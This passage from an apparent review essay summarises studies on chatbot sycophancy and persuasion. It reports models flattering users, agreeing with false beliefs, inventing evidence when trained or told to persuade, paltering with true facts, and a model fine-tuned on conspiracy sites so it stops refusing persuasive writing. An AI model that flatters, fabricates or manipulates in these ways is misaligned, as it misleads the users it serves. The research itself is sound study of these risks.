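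The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original rates of between 4 and 35 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on any of the four tests. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad but stated no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

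As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training. In most cases the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also often avoid contradicting others, so a model trained to be warm learns to do the same. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, but did not test this.

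The instructions given to an automated grader can have a similar effect. Developers often use a second LLM to grade answers in place of people, and they have to tell it what to value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They also wrote instructions favouring the opposite of each value, and trained a copy of a small Llama model under each set.

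After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the models trained to show the values and 36.9 per cent in the others, a gap of 2.95 points. Models trained with a neutral grader averaged 37.9 per cent. The gap had been 0.34 points at step 10 and was still widening when training stopped. But the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. When they drew 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a kindly worded instruction can teach a model to agree too much, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

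Agreement can also increase after training is over. Many chatbots now keep notes about their users and read them before answering. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across the 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was and not just to extra text. The total rise was only 2.42 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message.

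The profiles described invented people, and memories stored about real people may be sparser or messier. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first asked 11 chatbots for their view of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had condemned the writer of every post, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

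They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues had reported two of them in a 2025 preprint.) In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to approve about as often as commercial models do or to be critical. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the approving replies changed these ratings relative to the critical ones.

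| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in messages participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

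A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt. Warmth therefore seems to cause harm by changing what the chatbot says, as in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, rather than by making people easier to convince. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

Participants rated the approving chatbot's answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, reported more trust in its competence and integrity, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest. Participants who saw the chatbot as more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval.

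These experiments had no neutral condition because when the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic, rather than approving ones making them more stubborn. In the imagined conflicts, approval moved people away from Reddit readers' conclusions, which is at least some evidence of worse judgement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise for things they had done right.

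*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) added the missing comparison with people who had not talked to a chatbot. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before giving a final answer.

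The chatbots were sycophantic. Of the arguments they raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and they praised more than they criticised. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap between the two groups without a chatbot. If people had taken the sycophancy at face value, the gap should have widened. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82 per cent expected it to widen. People who used the chatbot were also somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

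A chatbot can still be informative when most of its arguments favour the user. The other 38 per cent may include something the user hadn't thought of, and people who expect flattery can discount it. But sycophancy did some harm. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of its arguments supporting that leaning rose to 77 per cent and the benefit almost vanished, although people moved no further apart than those who had used no chatbot.

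The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with no advice at all. The decisions also differed. People dividing a budget have little reason to resent a counterargument, but people who have fallen out with a friend are asking for a verdict on their own conduct. The study of decisions is evidence against the claim that, on average, chatbots leave users with less accurate beliefs, but the claim may still be true in situations like the imagined quarrels.

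### The commercial incentive

If people rate flattering answers more highly and come back for more, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a company that tracks how often people return will see the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI released the April update because trial users liked it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, and recommend that regulators require behavioural tests before release.

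But the incentive seems to have a limit. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users always want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like, which would give a company reason to keep the present level and little reason to raise it. OpenAI's experience also supports this, since the update that pleased its trial users lasted only a few days in general use.

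A company could have a motive to make its chatbot flatter users even if nobody enjoyed it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model of a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable to users who are unsure how reliable it is. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, they are less likely to find mistakes in answers close to what they already believe. When the company has advertised high enough precision, this alone gives it a reason to flatter. Removing rewards for agreement from training wouldn't remove the motive. Checking all answers equally often wouldn't make the chatbot honest either, because the company would then benefit from exaggeration, with answers as bold as those of a source that had the advertised precision. In this model the company cares about seeming reliable, which is close to what Plato held against the orators, and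 sycophancy is one way to seem reliable.

### Is it getting better?

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Letting three of the models reason for longer before answering made no consistent difference.

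Sycophancy is neither falling nor rising on this measure. But the measure covers only the slant of a first reply about mostly economic decisions, and a model could keep that slant while getting better at correcting false statements. Models vary widely at this, from under 1 to nearly 48 per cent in the Meta tests, and even models of the same generation from the same company can behave quite differently.

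### Chatbots that won't budge

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then suggested a different answer. On half of the questions the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and on the other half the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and Opus 5 21 per cent, so Opus 5 would look far better on an ordinary sycophancy test.

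The researchers then attributed the same suggestions to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or the result of a lookup. Sonnet 5 followed 98 per cent of these suggestions and Opus 5 only 27 per cent. Sonnet 5 gave in to users too readily, but it followed trustworthy sources 20 percentage points more often than a user's bare opinion. The difference for Opus 5 was just 6 points, so much of its apparent resistance to flattery was a general reluctance to change its answer.

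That reluctance has drawbacks for users. Someone who tells a chatbot that a rule changed last week may well be right, and the chatbot's training data can't show whether they are. When the researchers instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources, although the instructions had mentioned only users. In open models, the researchers disabled a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy. This left most other abilities intact but again made the models less responsive to good corrections.

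Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that yielding to users on facts is mainly a mistake in weighing evidence, and only partly an attempt to please. In one test, they told models that only an independent grader, and never the user, would see the answer. The models adopted the user's false belief about as often as before. A sophist would have no reason to flatter an absent audience, which suggests that a wish to please wasn't the main trigger. The test is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a habit that began with pleasing raters could persist when nobody is there to please. They recommend that tests for sycophancy also check whether a chatbot still changes its answer when it should.

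## What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Sycophancy mostly leaves users with the opinions they already had. Training a chatbot to change people's opinions is closer to what the sophists offered, and researchers can measure how this affects accuracy by counting the chatbot's false claims with and without the training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which they believe was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. The paper is the journal version of the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

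### Ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They told 19 LLMs to argue for political positions drawn from a balanced set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an LLM for an average of nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

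To train for persuasion, the researchers taught a separate copy of GPT-4o to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how much the participant's opinion would change. The training data were 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and the opinion changes that followed. This copy then served as a reward model, scoring at least 12 possible replies at each turn (20 in the last of the three studies) and selecting the best, a method called best-of-N selection. The score predicted a change of mind rather than a rater's approval, and the researchers did not train the reward model to account for whether a reply was true.

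Using a reward model to select replies added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, which had averaged 7.3 points without it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

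A second method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, made no detectable difference to persuasion.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training adds 1.59 points. OpenAI's later training could add more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The March version came out a month before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions, so it isn't clear which part of the training was responsible.

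The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight instructions. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which added 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political campaigners use, appealing to the listener's own moral values and hearing people out at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Information about the participant, such as their age, party and the reasons they had given for their view, added just 0.43 points. That gain is small given Socrates' claim in the *Phaedrus* that a good speaker must know each listener's soul.

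### Persuading with facts

The more persuasive chatbots made more checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasion between the experiment's conditions.

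The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more serious or better organised, which could explain some of the effect. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.99, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

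Aristotle would have had some reason to welcome chatbots that persuade by argument. But few people could examine the premises when a chatbot makes 25 claims in nine minutes.

### How many of the claims were accurate

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, which was 81 per cent of them. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the automated ones. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

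The table shows the changes in both persuasion and accuracy. For the instruction to use facts, the first figure is an average over all the models, and the second compares the newer GPT-4o's results under that instruction with its results under the others.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
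| Selection by the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.29 | −16 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make things up (Llama) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The three changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy the most, lowering the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The share for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Because GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 12 to 16 points between the two studies, comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than any overall ranking of models.

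The reward model is the clearest test of training for persuasion, because the researchers controlled it and changed nothing else. It lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, a small but real loss. The larger losses came from an instruction and from unpublished changes at OpenAI, which may not have been aimed at persuasion.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone used every method at once. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personal information. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0 per cent were inaccurate (29.7 in the preprint), compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate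 and 7 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations, and about 5 and 1 in an average one.

Persuasiveness and accuracy sometimes increase together. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Greater knowledge may explain both, since it gives a model more facts to use in its arguments.

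### Why the errors may be a by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues give two possible explanations for these results. False claims might persuade better than true ones, so any attempt to make a chatbot more persuasive would favour them. Or a persuasive chatbot might simply make more claims, including many that are poorly supported, and the resulting errors would not add to its persuasiveness. They found some evidence for the second explanation.

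The researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it became no more persuasive. The estimate is consistent with a gain in persuasion of at most about 0.3 points. This is a weak test because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little, and it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot invented half of its evidence.

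They also looked at every condition in the experiment and fitted the equation

average opinion change = a + b × inaccurate claims + c × total claims

When the total number of claims is fixed, each added inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so b estimates how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by making that swap. The estimate was not significantly above zero in any of the three studies. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

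An invented example shows how accuracy could fall anyway. Suppose a chatbot can offer ten solid facts that support its side, but an instruction or a reward leads it to make twenty claims. The ten it adds are less certain, and five of them are wrong. If every claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion whether or not it is true, the chatbot becomes 3 points more persuasive while its share of accurate claims drops from 100 to 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues' account of errors on rare facts makes this plausible, since a chatbot that needs many facts will soon have to use rare ones.

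The by-product explanation is only partly reassuring. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a chatbot can persuade without them, but a reward for persuasion won't discourage false claims that work just as well. A chatbot trained this way would resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, more than a liar.

Accuracy can improve without any loss of persuasion. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion unchanged. Some of those conversations were with GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have gained accuracy by imitating a more accurate model. If so, training on other examples might not produce the same gain.

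Stronger training could still reward deception. Choosing the best of 12 replies is fairly weak optimisation and leaves the chatbot unchanged. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used reinforcement learning, which does change the model, and traced fabricated claims to both deception and honest error.

### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, telling the chatbot to stick to the truth, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Their chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point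 scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points. About one respondent in ten in those two countries reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

Policy arguments with facts and evidence persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. But the facts were not always accurate, and in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's news service. In a commentary it quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that AI persuasion can spread errors unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

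The errors differed between the two sides even though the instructions were the same, which is hard to explain if chatbots make false claims only because somebody wants them to. Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know". A model may have picked up more false claims from text that supports one side, or have fewer accurate claims available for that side. An instruction to be truthful can make a chatbot less likely to make claims it can identify as false, but it does not help with errors the chatbot can't identify.

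### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company or campaign that trained its own chatbot would probably reward it for winning sales or votes, not for shifting people's ratings on an opinion scale. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from real descriptions of electronics on Amazon, campaign messages from real biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from real news articles.

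For every item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who each chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message that most of the simulated people preferred. The table shows results for a second version, in which the model also learned to predict what these people had said about the two messages. Afterwards, GPT-4o judged whether new messages misrepresented the facts. All figures are percentages, and a model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of the time against its original version.

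| Task | Model | Wins against its original version | Misleading messages before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Election | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 |
| Election | Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, including a rise of 188.6 per cent in false social media posts by Qwen. Across the 1,024 articles in the test, that is a rise from about 17 posts to about 49. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, from about 9 to 13, and Qwen had hardly become any better at selling. The sixth case is a clear exception, as Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

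El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by attributes such as age, income and education instead of biographies. The models won by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, but false campaign messages did not, on average. So whether competition for votes made the models less truthful depended on how the researchers described the voters.

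Two of the paper's examples support the idea that errors come with extra claims. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After the first kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the second it described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description. In the other example, the original model's post about a bombing in Pakistan gave no death toll. After training, the post gave the number of dead as 80, when the article said at least 78.

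The simulated customers, like the customers in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, had no way to check what they read. El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This confirms that the training worked on people, but they too were choosing between descriptions of products they had never seen. El and Zou suggest that real users who know something about the subject might punish invented details, so training on their choices could do less harm.

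### Which stage of training adds the persuasion

Errors may come from particular ways of training for persuasion, so it helps to know which ways make a model persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested three training stages in sequence on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They started from a copy that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it comply. They then trained it on persuasive arguments from a public Anthropic dataset. Finally, they used preference training on pairs of arguments from the same dataset, in which one argument had changed readers' minds more than the other.

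The 835 American participants each read texts about ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion by 73 per cent compared with the conspiracy stage alone, a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added almost nothing.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse, with no gain from imitation and a clear gain from a reward model. The two studies differ in so many ways that they may not conflict. Dalmiere and colleagues compared imitation with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which left much room for improvement, and their preference training reused data from the model's earlier training. They also acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and that they did not register their analysis in advance. They didn't measure the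 texts' accuracy, so nobody knows whether the more persuasive model made more false claims, or whether a model trained on conspiracy theories had much accuracy to lose.

### From paid surveys to ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to read or talk. Participants in the British study had to send only two messages to be paid, but the average conversation ran to seven turns, so most of them seem to have been interested. However, they had already set aside time for a survey. Long, fact-filled political discussions persuaded best, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep one up with a chatbot in their own time.

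Shorter contact has smaller effects. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved British participants by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. This advantage may not hold elsewhere. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive exchanges with an LLM were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, texts GPT-4 tailored to each reader did no better than neutral ones.

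The effects also fade. A month after the conversation, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in Britain, and about a third remained in the American election experiment.

People's beliefs about a chatbot also affect how much it persuades them. The voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Someone using a chatbot at home usually has no such warning and may be less wary, but may also have heard that the company behind it is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of perceived bias in short conversations where ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, even though it was defending the expert view and had been instructed not to invent evidence.

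The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The ranking of methods may carry over better, because earlier research found that treatments that work well on paid online participants also tend to work well on representative samples. Weighting the British results to match the population by age, sex and education did not change them substantially.

The findings on accuracy depend less on who the participants were than on what the researchers told the chatbots to do, because the chatbots made the claims. All 19 models had instructions to persuade, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of how often they are right when somebody asks a plain question. Most chatbots in ordinary use have no such instructions, though GPT-4o shifted opinions on feminism slightly even without them. The experiments more closely resemble a campaign, company or government setting up a chatbot to promote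 its views. Such an organisation could cheaply copy the methods that persuaded best, and the British results suggest that its chatbot would then make more false claims, even without instructions to do so.

None of these experiments measured whether people believed the false claims they heard. Participants rated political positions, candidates or products. Someone can come to support a policy for a bad reason and later forget the reason.

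## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

A chatbot built only to convince people could still leave them better informed if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Researchers call this greater ease a truth advantage, and Aristotle expected something like it in court. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives some reason to doubt it, because the most persuasive chatbots in the paper made more false claims. But those chatbots argued for political positions, which are rarely just true or false, and a direct test needs conclusions that someone can mark as right or wrong.

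### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for certainty or control, and concluded that facts will not change these beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that believers might not have heard good enough counter-evidence. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. Two people may also hold the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal can miss the evidence that convinced either of them, whereas a chatbot can respond to whatever each person brings up.

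The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. Some then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes, in which the model argued against the theory. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect had not faded two months later. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

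The paper has since needed a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected data, released in September, cover 2,044 people in the main analysis instead of 2,190 and still show a fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

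Facts seem to account for most of the chatbot's persuasive effect. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of its 128 claims as true and the other as misleading. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations and found that the effect survived most of the changes. A report published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that the approach also works on theories that are still emerging.

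None of this shows that true claims persuade better than false ones, because the chatbot argued only against the theories. An equally fluent chatbot might have done as well arguing for them. One hint of an advantage for truth came from the roughly 1 per cent of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. Their belief did not fall. But this group was tiny, and the chatbot may have made a poor case against a documented fact. Costello and colleagues named the comparison between true and false content as a key open question.

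### The same chatbot on both sides

Two years later, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. They chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have confused a comparison between weakening believers' belief and strengthening sceptics'. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

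In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and half of the conversations ended within about five minutes. Average belief in the theory started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance.

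The second experiment used GPT-4o as OpenAI had released it, and the ordinary safeguards made little difference. The third instructed the same model to argue only with accurate information. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the chatbot's supporting claims that an LLM with web access scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
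|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| As released | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 818 | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot relied on false claims much more when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, but it shifted people's beliefs by about the same amount. One participant in the second experiment was 49 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant was 99 per cent sure. Costello and colleagues suggest that people cannot check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, so false claims that look factual persuade them about as well as true ones.

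In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the averages don't show. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might contain some truth, while arguing against it led a smaller number to more or less abandon it. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 55 can fall 55 points but rise only 45. But the pattern returned in the fourth experiment, so truth may have some advantage when people change their minds completely.

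Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it misled them. In the first experiment, they scored the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it supported the theory and 3.84 when it opposed it. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative when it supported the theory, and they found it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the case for a theory and 0.37 after the case against. The researchers point out that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a supportive chatbot affirmed their judgement while an opposing one challenged it. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward conversations that made people's beliefs less accurate.

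### Undoing the damage

In the first experiment, some people heard a chatbot argue for a theory. The researchers told them afterwards that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level, and the participant who had become 99 per cent sure of a theory about aircraft trails finished at 10 per cent.

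So the new beliefs were easy to correct. But this correction came within minutes, addressed everything the first chatbot had got wrong, and began with an admission of deception. Few people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot will get a correction like that. Participants gave their final rating straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

### Arguing with accurate claims only

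In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. This gave truth a clear advantage: GPT-4o was almost as persuasive as it was without the instructions when it argued against the theories, but only about a third as persuasive when it argued for them.

The average rise in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.55 for two reasons. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support a theory, it did not really argue for it. Often it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did make the case, it was 64 per cent as effective as the ordinary GPT-4o, raising belief by about 7.6 points. By that reckoning, weaker arguments explain slightly more of the drop than failures to comply, although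 the researchers put more emphasis on the failures. The split is rough, because GPT-4o probably complied more readily when there was a better case for the theory.

The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. A chatbot that cannot invent evidence can still pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out the context that explains them, and place them side by side so they seem connected. Liang and colleagues found the same tactic, paltering, in their simulated shop. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation. Fact-checking each sentence would therefore miss much of the problem, as Slater feared.

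This experiment used separately recruited participants, who were about ten years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. This makes the comparison with the earlier experiments weaker than the comparison between this experiment's two sides, to which participants were randomly assigned.

### A model that would not do it

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models did much as GPT-4o had.

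| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against | Tried to support the theory when told to | False claims when told to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini and raised belief more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that the false claims made the case persuasive.

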